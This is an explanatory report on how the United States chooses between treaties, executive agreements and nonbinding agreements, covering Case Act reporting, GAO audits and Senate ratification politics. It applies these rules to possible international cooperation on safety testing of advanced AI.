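# Why the United States prefers nonbinding international agreements, and what that means for cooperation on AI

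## The forms an American international agreement can take

In an international agreement, two or more governments set down what each of them will do. The United States uses several legal forms for these agreements, which differ in whether breaking them violates international law and in whose approval the president needs at home. For the country's first hundred years, presidents sent nearly every important agreement to the Senate for a two-thirds vote. They now send few, relying instead on other forms and increasingly on agreements that create no legal duty at all. Governments that want to cooperate on advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems and the computing power behind them, face the same choice of form.

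### Treaties and other binding agreements

International lawyers and American lawyers use the word "treaty" differently. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets the rules for making and keeping treaties, defines a treaty in Article 2 as a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law", whatever the document is called and whatever procedure each country followed at home. In American law, an agreement is a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present have approved it, as Article II of the Constitution requires. American lawyers call every other binding agreement an executive agreement. A trade pact that passed both houses of Congress by simple majority is therefore an executive agreement in American law, even though it is a treaty under the Vienna Convention.

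Both kinds of agreement bind the country equally under international law. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway describe the legal consequences in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023). Each state must perform its obligations, a rule known as *pacta sunt servanda*. A state that fails to do so is responsible for the breach, and the other side may claim reparation or take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that international law permits in response to a breach.

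An Article II treaty is the hardest of the binding forms to make. The president's negotiators agree on the text, and the president may ratify it if two-thirds of the senators present consent. The House of Representatives has no vote. The treaty also has the widest reach of the binding forms. Under the Supreme Court's 1920 decision in *Missouri v. Holland*, it appears to extend even to some subjects on which Congress could not legislate without a treaty.

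The Constitution does not mention executive agreements, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)*, the United States has made them since the Second Congress, in the early 1790s. The most common kind is the congressional-executive agreement, which rests on an ordinary law and needs a majority in each house. Congress can authorise the president to negotiate on a subject, or it can approve a finished text, as it did with NAFTA and other big trade agreements. These agreements can cover only subjects within Congress's own lawmaking powers, which are broad but have limits.

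The executive branch can make an international agreement with little explicit permission from Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) reviews the legal authorities that the State Department has published for its executive agreements since late 2023. The department relied most on statutes, some of which contain no express permission to make agreements. For one agreement with Canada on flood risk in the Columbia River Basin, the department cited an existing treaty and a law that only appropriated the money.

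An earlier treaty can also give the president authority to make an agreement. Because the Senate has already approved the parent treaty, the president can make the later agreement without another Senate vote, as long as it stays within what the parent treaty allows. In the 1950s the Supreme Court upheld an agreement of this kind about who could try American soldiers in Japan for crimes. The Senate had approved a security treaty that provided for such agreements, and knew at the time that this one was coming. It is unclear whether the Court would have ruled the same way if the senators had not known.

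The president can make a sole executive agreement without a vote in either house of Congress. Such an agreement can cover only matters within the president's own constitutional powers, and most commentators think these are few, mainly recognizing foreign governments and settling international claims. In practice the State Department goes further, and the Congressional Research Service found that it cited the president's powers alone for a security agreement with Ukraine and for a US–Ukrainian reconstruction fund. Courts have not defined the limit in much detail.

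Agreements do not always fit neatly into one of these categories. The American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarise the law for judges and practitioners, acknowledges in the ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments in the U.S. Foreign Relations Law Restatement* that reasonable people classify the same agreement differently, and that some agreements rest on several sources of authority at once. There is also no firm rule for deciding which agreements must go to the Senate. The 2004 version of the State Department's Foreign Affairs Manual lists factors for officials to weigh, including whether the agreement is meant to affect state laws, whether it can take effect without new legislation, how the country has handled similar agreements, and what Congress would prefer.

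### Nonbinding agreements

A nonbinding agreement is an agreement between states, or between a state and an international organisation, that international law does not govern. A government that breaks one commits no legal wrong, so it owes no reparation and the rules on countermeasures do not apply.

A nonbinding agreement can be as minor as an email fixing the date of a meeting, but Bradley and colleagues single out two types as the most significant. The first, the joint statement, is a text that governments issue after a meeting to record what they agreed or intend to do. It usually reads like a press release, and governments nearly always publish it. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill announced their postwar aims this way in the Atlantic Charter of 1941. The second, the formal nonbinding agreement, looks much more like a treaty, with numbered articles and often clauses on how it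 starts and ends. Many are titled "memorandum of understanding". Most deal with technical cooperation between regulators, though some are more ambitious, such as the Artemis Accords of 2020 on the exploration of space.

In 2025, when the United States described its practice to the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that studies and codifies international law, it urged the commission to drop the phrase "nonbinding agreement" from its own project. The government prefers "instrument" or "arrangement" because "agree" and "agreement" are among the few words negotiators can use to signal that a text is binding, and they couldn't use them that way if people also applied them to nonbinding texts. Bradley and colleagues keep "agreement" because they think it best reflects the part these documents play between states, though the choice of label makes no substantive difference.

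"Soft law" is a loose term for commitments that are weak in some way, whether vague, undemanding, without means of enforcement, or without legal force. A ratified treaty can be weak if it requires almost nothing. Writers often treat the term as a synonym for "nonbinding agreement," but a nonbinding agreement need not be weak in any way other than lacking legal force. Two governments can promise each other exact quantities by exact dates, with inspections, in a text that neither regards as law.

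### How lawyers tell the two apart

To decide whether an international document is legally binding, the United States looks mainly to what the parties intended. Robert Dalton, then the State Department's assistant legal adviser for treaty affairs, set out this test in a 1994 memorandum, *International Documents of a Non-Legally Binding Character*. It says lawyers should look for intent in the document's language and context, the circumstances in which the parties concluded it, and the explanations they gave. It also says that a document's title does not settle whether it is binding.

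The Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023) uses the same test. Its rules implement the Case Act, the 1972 law under which the State Department reports executive agreements to Congress. They also require that the undertaking be more than trivial and, normally, that its terms be specific enough to judge whether a party has performed. A promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system" is too vague. But intent takes priority over these conditions. Articles 55 and 56 of the United Nations Charter are about as general as that promise, yet they bind because the states that signed the Charter meant them to.

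Some lawyers prefer an objective test based on the agreement's subject, text and context, excluding other evidence of what the negotiators intended. The two tests usually give the same answer, but they can differ when one side says afterwards that it never meant to be bound. Bahrain's foreign minister took that position about minutes he had signed with Qatar in 1990. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the minutes were binding anyway, because the text recorded commitments that both governments had accepted.

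Governments sometimes disagree about whether an agreement between them is binding. In the 1990s the United States regarded certain defence memoranda as binding, while Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom regarded them as nonbinding. The United States later disagreed with Iran about the status of the 2015 nuclear deal and with Mexico about the status of a 2019 migration agreement.

To prevent such disputes, the State Department advises negotiators in its *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* to avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake" in a nonbinding text, and to write "should", "intend to" or "expect to" instead. The text should call the governments "participants" rather than "parties", and use "come into operation" rather than "enter into force". Depending on the circumstances, a sentence stating that the text is not legally binding may also help. The department recommends leaving out "will"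 too. Many governments use it as the standard nonbinding alternative to "shall", but American lawyers do not take it as proof that a promise is nonbinding.

The choice of verb can determine whether a provision is binding. The Paris Agreement on climate change is a binding agreement, but its clause on national emission targets uses "should" instead of "shall", the usual word for a duty. American officials relied on that wording to treat the targets as nonbinding.

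Suppose, then, that the United States and another country want to exchange the results of safety tests on advanced AI systems. As a binding duty, the clause might run:

> Each Party shall provide the other Party with the full results of its safety tests of any advanced AI system within 30 days of completing them.

As a nonbinding intention, it might run:

> Each Participant intends to provide the other Participant with the full results of its safety tests of any advanced AI system within 30 days of completing them.

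The second version is just as precise as the first. Suppose one government finishes a test, finds something alarming and keeps the results to itself. Under the first version, it has broken international law. The other government is legally entitled to demand the results and can claim reparation for any harm caused by withholding them. It can also take countermeasures within legal limits. It could take the case to an international court only if both countries had accepted that court's jurisdiction, and often they have not.

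Under the second clause, the government that kept silent has broken no law. The other government can protest, stop sharing its own results or call off the arrangement, and it needs no legal justification because it never had a legal duty to share. Dalton's *International Documents of a Non-Legally Binding Character* quotes the State Department's explanation that breaking a political promise carries no legal penalty, but the other side has every reason to expect performance and may make "an appropriate political response".

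Some parts of such a deal would have to be binding, whatever the two governments preferred. The United States told the International Law Commission that nonbinding texts are unsuitable for allocating intellectual property or creating obligations to share costs. Such texts also generally cannot give one country's staff legal immunities on another's territory. Immunity from local prosecution for testers posted in each other's laboratories, for example, would generally require a binding agreement.

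### Where the president's power comes from

The Constitution contains nothing about nonbinding agreements. Neither the Supreme Court nor the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch its most authoritative legal advice, has ruled on the president's power to make them. In practice, presidents make them on almost any subject without asking anyone's approval.

The usual justification for nonbinding agreements is that the president runs the country's diplomacy. The president appoints ambassadors with the Senate's consent, receives foreign ones, directs the State Department and speaks for the country abroad. On this view, a nonbinding agreement is another way to tell a foreign government what the United States plans to do. The State Department makes the same argument. Since late 2023, it has had to give Congress a legal basis for each significant nonbinding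 agreement it reports. The Congressional Research Service found that the department gave the same statement in every case published through July 2026, that Article II gives the president authority to represent the nation, communicate with foreign governments and choose the form that diplomacy takes. The department used this statement for a memorandum with Iran and for a multilateral understanding on the military use of AI.

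In their 2009 law review article *"Political" Commitments & the Constitution*, Duncan Hollis and Joshua Newcomer argue that no existing theory of presidential power supports a general power to make nonbinding agreements. The treaty power concerns legal obligations, which these agreements are designed to avoid, and the president's wider foreign affairs powers are too disputed to settle the question. Hollis and Newcomer do find a limited power, based mainly on the long practice of presidents and Congress. In their view, Congress may demand information about nonbinding agreements and, in rare cases, must approve them. Approval is required when the text is exceptionally formal, substantial and elaborate in the organisation it sets up, or when it comes so close to a legal commitment that it looks like a way round the treaty process. A detailed AI agreement with a standing inspection body might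 well meet that description.

Michael Ramsey, a law professor at the University of San Diego, argues in *Political Commitments and Executive Power* (2009) that the president's power to make nonbinding agreements is easier to justify than others had suggested. Article II opens by giving the president "the executive power," and Ramsey reads this vesting clause as covering any foreign affairs power that the Constitution does not place elsewhere. On this reading, the president can make a nonbinding promise alone, much as George Washington proclaimed American neutrality on his own authority. But scholars contest this reading, and Ramsey concedes that without it nonbinding agreements have no firm constitutional basis.

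The Iran nuclear deal made Ramsey warier of nonbinding agreements. In a 2015 post republished by the Tenth Amendment Center, he argued that a president must make clear to Congress and to the other governments that an agreement is nonbinding, because otherwise it may bind the country without the Senate's consent. He also objected to promises that extend past the president's own term, because no president can speak for the next one. In another post on the Center's site, about his 2016 article on the subject, Ramsey still accepted in principle that presidents have the power to make nonbinding agreements, but warned that without safeguards they could use it to evade the Senate.

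All three scholars accept that presidents may make nonbinding agreements, and most of these agreements would be permissible under either account. They disagree only over whether an agreement can be so important that Congress must approve it even if it is nonbinding.

### Why a nonbinding agreement is not American law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes the Constitution, federal laws made under it, and treaties the supreme law of the land. Nonbinding agreements are not on that list. The Supreme Court has given similar force to some sole executive agreements, but only binding ones, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) it called even that power "narrow and strictly limited". Bradley and colleagues add that a president can make nonbinding agreements on practically anything, so if they counted as law, the president could legislate alone.

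Nonbinding agreements can still shape domestic law in other ways. American bank regulators wrote binding rules based on the Basel Accords, which are nonbinding international standards for banks. Congress passed the Clean Diamond Trade Act to carry out a nonbinding scheme against the trade in conflict diamonds. A court might conceivably set aside a state law because it conflicts with foreign policy expressed in a nonbinding agreement. The Supreme Court did something similar in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), but the agreement in that case was binding.

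The president could promise to share with another government any AI test results that federal agencies already hold and may lawfully share. If a private company held the results and declined to hand them over, the president would need a statute to demand them, because the promise itself would not give him or her that power.

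## How common nonbinding agreements have become, and what Congress is told

In the 1990s, presidents sent the Senate about two dozen treaties a year. They now send a handful, and they also make fewer executive agreements. Nonbinding agreements have multiplied over the same decades, but nobody knows exactly how many there are, because until September 2023 no law required the government to report them or even keep a list.

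### The fall in binding agreements

Bradley and colleagues collected these figures on binding agreements:

| President | Treaties sent to the Senate | Executive agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Bill Clinton | about 23 a year | 257 a year |
| George W. Bush | about 12 a year | 230 a year |
| Barack Obama | about 5 a year | 148 a year |
| Donald Trump, first term | 5 in the first three and a half years | 108 in 2017, down to 68 in 2020 |
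| Joe Biden, to the end of 2022 | 3 in two years | 75 in 2021, 62 in 2022 |

Biden's three treaties dealt with refrigerant gases that warm the climate, extradition with Albania, and the entry of Finland and Sweden into NATO.

The figures for executive agreements come from two different counts. The political scientist Jeffrey Peake calculated the averages for Clinton, Bush and Obama from the agreements each president signed. The later figures cover only the agreements the State Department published in its official series. Until 2023 the department could leave out agreements it thought too minor to interest the public, and Bradley and colleagues had found in earlier work that it published less than half of what it reported to Congress. The drop from 257 a year to 62 therefore exaggerates the decline. Some decline seems real, because Peake's average fell from 257 to 148 and the published series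 fell from 102 in 2016 to 62 in 2022.

A more recent report, *International Commitments* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, covers the 311 agreements that the State Department reported to Congress between October 2023 and March 2025. According to Hollis (2026), in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, 88 of them were nonbinding. That leaves 223 binding agreements in eighteen months, or about 150 a year, which is close to the Obama average and more than double the published total for 2022. This doesn't show that presidents have gone back to binding agreements, because the State Department now has to report an agreement soon after the governments sign it, and the 223 may include some that have not taken effect and never will.

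### Counting the nonbinding ones

Before 2023, anyone who wanted to count nonbinding agreements had to search for them. Bradley and colleagues built two databases. For the first, they collected more than 800 joint statements from the White House and the State Department by searching the presidents' published papers, State Department press releases and the department's annual digest of legal practice.

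To build the second database, of formal nonbinding agreements, the researchers looked at 82 agencies and offices that seemed likely to make them. Only eleven had substantial collections online. The researchers then sent 23 freedom-of-information requests for unclassified agreements from 1989 to 2019, and sued the departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security, which had been among the least responsive. State and Defense settled, and all three handed over documents. By May 2023 the database held more than 2,400 agreements from 34 agencies. The researchers also interviewed officials at several agencies about how and why their agencies made such agreements.

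The number of formal nonbinding agreements in the database rises gradually from 1989 and faster from the late 2000s. It jumps in 2013, when the Energy Department and two financial regulators made an unusually large number. It dips in the last few years, perhaps because agencies were slow to post recent agreements. The researchers also compared the total, including joint statements, with the binding agreements the State Department reported to Congress from 1989 to 2016. By the end of that period, nonbinding agreements were beginning to outnumber binding ones.

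The State Department took part in only 252 of the formal agreements, about a tenth. The Defense Department had 540, the Energy Department had 318, and the health, commerce and transportation departments each had more than a hundred. Other agencies had no duty to tell the State Department about these agreements, so it often did not know they existed.

About 24 percent of the formal nonbinding agreements dealt with finance, trade and investment, compared with 14 percent of binding executive agreements. Energy and the environment accounted for about 21 percent of the nonbinding agreements and 9 percent of the binding ones. Defence made up 14 percent of the nonbinding agreements and 25 percent of the binding ones, though that gap may only reflect how little the Defense Department discloses. A search of the texts found that just over half the agreements provided for exchanging information and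 a fifth mentioned inspections.

Negotiators often did not follow the State Department's advice on wording. Of the formal agreements, 69 percent used "will" and 45 percent used "shall". The study's percentages imply that only about two in five explicitly said they were nonbinding, and nearly a third of those still used "shall". Joint statements used "will" even more often, in 84 percent of cases.

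Binding and nonbinding agreements sometimes had nearly the same content. In May 2013 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear plants, agreed with Vietnam to exchange technical information on nuclear safety. Four months later it made an almost identical agreement with Australia. The State Department reported the Vietnamese agreement to Congress because it was binding. The Australian one was nonbinding, and Bradley and colleagues got it through a freedom-of-information request.

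The databases have large gaps, which bias the results in different directions. Most agencies kept no central file of their nonbinding agreements, and older records are harder to find, so some of the apparent growth may only reflect better record-keeping. The researchers think the growth is real, partly because nearly all the officials they interviewed said their agencies were relying more on these agreements.

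The total is too low, mostly because many Defense Department agreements are missing. In response to the lawsuit, the department identified about 6,000 documents, more than the researchers had found in the rest of the government combined, but it had handed over only several hundred of them when the study went to press. A government lawyer told the researchers that the department makes "many hundreds and hundreds" of nonbinding agreements a year. The comparison with binding agreements also stops in 2016 because the researchers' list of binding agreements ends there.

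Mexican records also suggest that Congress was not told about many agreements. Bradley and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Guillermo Garcia Sanchez, who used Mexico's freedom-of-information law to find 1,832 agreements between Mexico and American public bodies from 2000 to 2021. More than 300 were with the federal government, yet the State Department had reported only 67 to Congress. Mexico apparently regarded the agreements as binding. The American officials who signed them may have considered them nonbinding, in which case they had no duty to report them.

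### The same trend in other countries

Bradley and colleagues also surveyed officials and scholars in thirteen other countries and the European Union. Most reported that nonbinding agreements had become more common, although some were unsure because their governments do not publish them. Only the Dutch respondent had seen no increase. The Canadian respondent said that Canada now makes hundreds a year, and the Mexican respondent said that 70 percent of the agreements sent to the foreign ministry for review are nonbinding. In 2019 Canada's treaty department asked eight governments, including its own, similar questions, and all eight reported growth. Most of this evidence is specialists' impressions, because few governments keep full records.

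Other legislatures have also noticed that they are not told about many of these agreements. In Britain, the government must lay a treaty before Parliament for at least 21 days before ratifying it, but this rule doesn't cover nonbinding agreements. In 2021 a committee of the House of Lords asked ministers to report the important ones too, and the question came up again in 2022 when the government used a nonbinding agreement to arrange the transfer of asylum seekers to Rwanda. Spain passed a law in 2014 requiring a public registry of such agreements, but had not set one up nine years later. The United States now has fairly strict rules by comparison.

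### What the Case Act now requires

Congress passed the Case Act in 1972, after a congressional subcommittee discovered military aid and base agreements that the executive branch had made without telling Congress. The Act gave the State Department 60 days to send Congress each executive agreement once it had taken effect, and did not cover nonbinding agreements. In December 2022 Congress amended the Act to cover some of those too, starting in September 2023. The procedure for a nonbinding agreement now has five steps:

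1. The agency that made the agreement decides whether it is a "qualifying non-binding instrument", the Act's term for one that the government must report. The main test is whether it "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on American foreign policy. The State Department's rules list factors to weigh, including whether the agreement creates a new commitment or risk for the whole country, affects the rights of people in the United States, has budgetary effects, or interests Congress or the public.
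2. Within 15 days of concluding the agreement, the agency sends the State Department the text and a description of the legal authority for it.
3. The State Department sends both to the leaders of the House and Senate and to the two foreign affairs committees in its next monthly report. It reports each agreement once after signature and again after it takes effect.
4. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, the department publishes the text and the legal authority on its website. It does not have to publish classified agreements, certain military and foreign aid agreements, technical follow-ups to agreements that are already public, or agreements that someone else has published.
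5. GAO audits the department's performance every three years, for nine years.

Binding executive agreements follow much the same timetable, but the State Department must report all of them, however minor, and an agency must consult the department before signing one. Agencies don't need the department's permission to make nonbinding agreements. The Act gives Congress information about both kinds of agreement but no power to block either.

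The chair or the senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee can also request an unreported nonbinding agreement. A written request makes the agreement a qualifying instrument, whatever its importance. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this power to request the arrangements under which El Salvador was detaining people whom the United States had removed. According to the Congressional Research Service, the State Department included the diplomatic notes in its report the following month. The power is useful only when somebody in Congress already knows that an agreement exists. In this case, the secretary of state had announced it.

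The amendments also exempt any nonbinding agreement made or carried out under the legal authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or an intelligence agency, regardless of its importance or whether it is classified. Because the exemption takes these agreements out of the definition of a qualifying instrument, Bradley and colleagues think that even a written request from a committee chair would not bring them under the Act.

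Bradley and colleagues want Congress to narrow or remove the exemption and to stop limiting reports to significant agreements. The government would then report any written agreement that looks like a contract, with numbered parts, a date and signature lines. They accept that this would take up agencies' time and might put off foreign partners who want secrecy. Officials might also switch to phone calls and unsigned notes to avoid reporting. The researchers think there would be little of this, because officials and their successors need a shared text to work from, and because most of the secrecy the researchers found arose from having no procedure for disclosure.

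### The first audit

GAO found that the State Department had reported 90 of the 311 agreements late, on average 2.3 monthly reports after they were due. Congress did not learn of one agreement concluded in November 2024 until the end of March 2025, almost five months later. The department reported 25 percent of nonbinding agreements late, compared with 30 percent of binding ones.

The difference was larger for publication. From a sample of 156 agreements, GAO estimated that the department had published all the nonbinding agreements it was supposed to, 78 percent of them on time. It had published 77 percent of the binding ones, and only 38 percent on time. Even published agreements are hard to find, because the department spreads the texts and legal authorities over four web pages with no common search. A reader who wants one nonbinding agreement may have to open dozens of monthly files and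 match reference numbers by hand.

Officials blamed problems such as staff turnover, signed copies that were slow to arrive from abroad, and discussions about whether an agreement qualified. But GAO also found that the State Department does not record when agencies submit their agreements, so it cannot easily tell which agencies are late. It also does not ask agencies to confirm that they have sent everything. The 2022 law gave the department 270 days to set up a way for its staff to report violations, but it still had not done so by May 2026.

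The department also gave little detail about legal authority. For binding agreements, it generally named particular statutes, treaties or parts of the Constitution, but for nonbinding ones it gave only its standard statement about the president's diplomatic powers. GAO traced the problem to the form that the department sends out each month. The regulations require agencies to describe the legal authority for each nonbinding agreement, but the form has no question about it.

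The list that the State Department (2026) sent to Congress on 30 January 2026 is typical. It contains twelve nonbinding agreements, including five on transferring migrants to countries other than their own and five on health programmes in Africa. The department gives the legal authority for all twelve in one paragraph and says in a single sentence that none is expected to need new legislation or regulations. Congress can learn very little from a paragraph that covers both public health in Uganda and the removal of migrants to Palau. One of the twelve, a note to Guyana dated 25 November, should have been in the December report.

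The State Department accepted five of GAO's seven recommendations, including better tracking, a new form and a better website. It refused to ask agencies to confirm periodically that they had submitted all their agreements, calling this unreasonable. It also said it already had written procedures for publishing on time, but GAO found that it had only updated its regulations. Hollis, who once worked in the department's treaty office, reports that the department also objected that none of its 500 or so other mandatory reports requires agencies to confirm anything similar. He thinks decades of late reporting justify the extra demand. He writes that officials build careers by negotiating agreements but get little credit for reporting them to Congress.

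### Why the reported share is misleading

Only 28 percent of the agreements in the audit were nonbinding, but this does not refute the claim that nonbinding agreements are overtaking binding ones, because the Act covers binding agreements more fully. The binding total includes minor agreements and those of the Defense Department, while the nonbinding total excludes agreements that agencies thought insignificant and all those made under defence or intelligence authorities. GAO also counted only the unclassified agreements that agencies had submitted, and did not look for any they had failed to report.

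The Defense Department's missing agreements could mean that nonbinding agreements outnumber binding ones. If the 6,000 documents it identified for 1989 to 2019 were all separate agreements, the department made nearly 200 a year. At that rate, it would have made about 290 in the eighteen months the audit covered, more than the 223 binding agreements reported by the whole government. This estimate is rough, because some of the documents may not be separate agreements and the rate may have changed since 2019.

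In 2023 Bradley and colleagues feared that the State Department would interpret "significant" as narrowly as it does for its annual digest, which had included only 112 formal nonbinding agreements in three decades. The audit eases that worry, since the department reported 88 nonbinding agreements in a year and a half. But the audit does not show whether nonbinding agreements now outnumber binding ones, and the 2023 databases remain the best evidence on that question.

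A second audit, GAO's *International Agreements* (2026), covers 303 arrangements for developing, producing or lending military equipment and sharing test facilities, which the Army, Navy and Air Force made or amended in fiscal years 2021 to 2025. Together they were worth $64 billion, counting contributions from both sides. The number made or amended each year fell from 73 in 2022 to 58 in 2025, and their yearly value fell by 87 percent between 2021 and 2025. But GAO combined binding and nonbinding arrangements and left out several common types, so its figures cannot show whether the Defense Department is making fewer nonbinding agreements overall.

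Officials attributed the fall to staff shortages, slow approvals and a stricter interpretation of the rules on sharing costs. Reviews by the department's senior offices usually took three to fifteen months, and some Air Force proposals had been waiting since 2023. In January 2025 the department also paused some arrangements for at least six months to check that they fitted the new administration's priorities. The Pentagon can therefore be slow to make an agreement even when it doesn't have to report it to Congress.

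### The lawsuit over unpublished agreements

GAO's first audit covered the department's reporting only up to March 2025, and Hollis argues that the second Trump administration has done worse since then. He was writing in *Lawfare*, a national security law publication whose publisher is suing the State Department over the same issue. The publisher filed suit on 6 March 2026, alleging that the department has broken the 120-day rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Department Sued Over International Agreement Disclosures* (2026). The missing texts allegedly include deportation deals with Central American countries and defence agreements in the Middle East.

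Summaries of the case differ on when the problem began. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Lawfare Institute v. United States Department of State* dates the alleged failure to July 2025, after staff cuts at the department, while the legal website Law.co dates it to early 2025. The Congressional Research Service noted in September 2026 that the department had since published legal authority information for the months up to July 2026, though some texts may still not be online.

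The State Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Lawfare lacked standing, meaning an injury that would entitle it to sue. On 31 August 2026 the court rejected most of the department's arguments. It called the Case Act "a quintessential public-disclosure law" and held that Lawfare was injured if it could not get information that the Act requires the department to publish. Some other courts would also ask what further harm the lack of information had caused. The court has not yet decided whether the department broke the law.

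The ruling is unusual because courts often refuse to hear challenges to the executive branch's conduct of foreign policy. If it stands, outsiders will be able to sue when the State Department fails to publish an agreement. The ruling would not help with disputes over what Congress receives, such as the confusion in 2026 about which law the department was following when it sent Congress a memorandum with Iran. It also could not help anyone obtain an agreement that the Act exempts.

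### AI agreements made by the Pentagon or an intelligence agency

Suppose the Commerce Department and an American intelligence agency each make a nonbinding agreement with a British counterpart to share tests of whether new AI systems can carry out cyberattacks. The two texts are identical, and both matter to American foreign policy. The Commerce Department would have 15 days to send its agreement to the State Department. The foreign affairs committees would receive it in the next monthly report. The public could read it within 120 days after it takes effect, unless it was classified.

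If the intelligence agency relied on its own legal authorities, it would not have to send its agreement to the State Department, and the foreign affairs committees would get no report. A chair who heard about the agreement anyway probably could not use the Act to demand it. Other committees might still learn of it through their oversight of the agency or its budget. Researchers could file freedom-of-information requests, but Bradley and colleagues requested only unclassified documents and still needed lawsuits and more than two years to get some of them.

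If the intelligence agency made a binding agreement instead, it would have to consult the State Department before signing, and the department would have to report the agreement to Congress. If the agreement were classified, the department would deliver a paper copy. An agency that wanted to keep an AI agreement from the foreign affairs committees would therefore have a reason to make it nonbinding.

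An agreement on military AI is not automatically exempt, because the exemption depends on whose legal authorities the government uses. For example, the State Department has reported a multilateral political understanding on the military use of AI. But the exemption also covers agreements "implemented" under defence or intelligence authorities, so officials could argue that it applies to an AI agreement that the White House negotiates and the Pentagon carries out. An agreement whose inspections or monitoring depend on military or intelligence staff might well fit that description.

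Without rewriting the Case Act, Congress could require reports on nonbinding agreements that the act exempts. It has already done so for AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A 2023 law requires the Defense Department to give the relevant committees its nonbinding agreements under that partnership. A similar law for advanced AI could also cover the intelligence agencies. The reporting should be manageable for the Defense Department, at least, because its general counsel already keeps a central file of its completed international arrangements.

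## Why presidents choose nonbinding agreements

Federal agencies make thousands of nonbinding agreements with foreign regulators that nobody would have sent to the Senate in any form. The usual explanation for nonbinding agreements, that presidents have stopped sending treaties to the Senate because it has stopped approving them, accounts for a few of the most important ones but not for these. The officials who negotiate the agency agreements give more mundane reasons, and most of those reasons also apply outside the United States.

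### The Senate's two-thirds rule

If all 100 senators vote, 34 of them can defeat a treaty. Opponents often don't need a vote. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), the Foreign Relations Committee can decline to act on a treaty, which then stays there from one Congress to the next. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea went to the Senate in 1994 and has never had a floor vote. When a treaty reaches the floor, opponents can prolong the debate until 60 senators vote to end it. A simple majority can also amend the text, and the president would then have to persuade the other governments to accept the change.

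In July 2015 a House committee asked Secretary of State John Kerry why the Obama administration had not submitted its nuclear deal with Iran as a treaty. Kerry, who had spent 28 years in the Senate and had chaired its Foreign Relations Committee, answered that getting treaties through the Senate had become "physically impossible" (quoted in Bradley et al.).

The best evidence for Kerry's claim is the Senate's rejection of the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in December 2012. George W. Bush's administration had negotiated the convention, using the Americans with Disabilities Act as the model, according to PolitiFact's *38 Republicans vote against ratification* (2012). Bob Dole, a former Republican leader of the Senate, came to the chamber in a wheelchair to support it. The vote was 61 to 38 in favor, five short of the 66 needed (Human Rights Watch, 2012). All 38 opponents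 were Republicans. James Inhofe, one of the 38, argued that the convention could infringe American sovereignty and hinder parents who wanted to homeschool disabled children (Wireless RERC, *Senate Votes No on the U.N. Convention on the Rights of Persons*, 2012). Supporters replied that it would not change American law.

Steven Groves (2015), in *What John Kerry Gets Wrong About the Senate*, objected that the Senate had approved more than 160 treaties under George W. Bush, and that Kerry himself had steered a major arms treaty through as committee chairman. Groves, a fellow at the conservative Heritage Foundation, concluded that only unpopular treaties fail. The figure of 160 is less impressive than it looks. Bush sent the Senate only about a dozen treaties a year, so many of the 160 were probably left over from earlier presidents. "Unpopular" is also an odd word for a convention that won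 62 percent of the votes. But Groves was right that the Senate could still approve treaties, and it has approved others since:

| Treaty | Date of vote | Yes–no | Yes votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow Treaty (US and Russian nuclear weapons) | March 2003 | 95–0 | 64 |
| New START (US and Russian nuclear weapons) | December 2010 | 71–26 | 65 |
| Disability rights convention | December 2012 | 61–38 | 66 |
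| Finland and Sweden's entry into NATO | August 2022 | 95–1 | 64 |
| Kigali Amendment (refrigerant gases) | September 2022 | 69–27 | 64 |

New START was harder to pass than its margin suggests. American military leaders and nearly every living Republican who had run the State or Defense Department supported it, yet 13 Republican senators had to defy their party's leaders to approve it, as Brookings reported. Without them it would have had 58 votes. Jon Kyl, a Republican who had led the campaign against a nuclear test ban treaty in 1999, wanted more done first to modernize American nuclear weapons. After Republicans gained six Senate seats in the November elections, a Senate staffer told Arms Control Today that "the price for New START just went up". The treaty passed in the last days of the outgoing Senate, with fewer yes votes than any earlier arms treaty of its kind, according to The Washington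 Times (2010).

The Kigali Amendment had advantages that few treaties have. *U.S. Senate Approves Kigali Amendments Governing HFC Emissions* (The National Law Review, 2022) explained that Senate approval changed little at home because Congress had already passed a bipartisan law in 2020 to phase down the gases it covers. One senator gave the existing law as a reason for voting yes, according to the Congressional Record. American manufacturers expected to gain, and the US Chamber of Commerce lobbied for approval. *Kigali climate treaty clears Senate hurdle* (Dillon, 2022) found that more than half of Senate Republicans still opposed moving the amendment forward.

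The Senate vote on admitting Finland and Sweden to NATO was easy because Russia had invaded Ukraine in February 2022. One senator voted against and one voted "present" (Senate Periodical Press Gallery, 2022). PBS reported that Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, wished "good luck" to any colleague looking for a defensible excuse to vote no.

So a president can still get a treaty through the Senate if it has strong backing in both parties, particularly if it requires little new from the United States. Kerry's claim holds for treaties that one party opposes as a bloc. It probably also holds for some treaties that never reached a vote, because presidents rarely submit an agreement they expect the Senate to reject. Nobody can count the agreements that presidents withheld for this reason, but Kerry's testimony is unusually direct evidence that the Iran deal was one of them.

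The two-thirds rule is as old as the Constitution, so it can't by itself explain why treaties have become rare since the 1990s. Growing partisanship seems the most likely cause. But presidents have also lost interest in treaties for reasons of their own. Donald Trump sent the Senate very few in his first term, although his party controlled it throughout. He never submitted the Kigali Amendment, even after a group of Republicans asked him to, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate ratifies treaty to curb emissions of greenhouse gas refrigerants* (2022).

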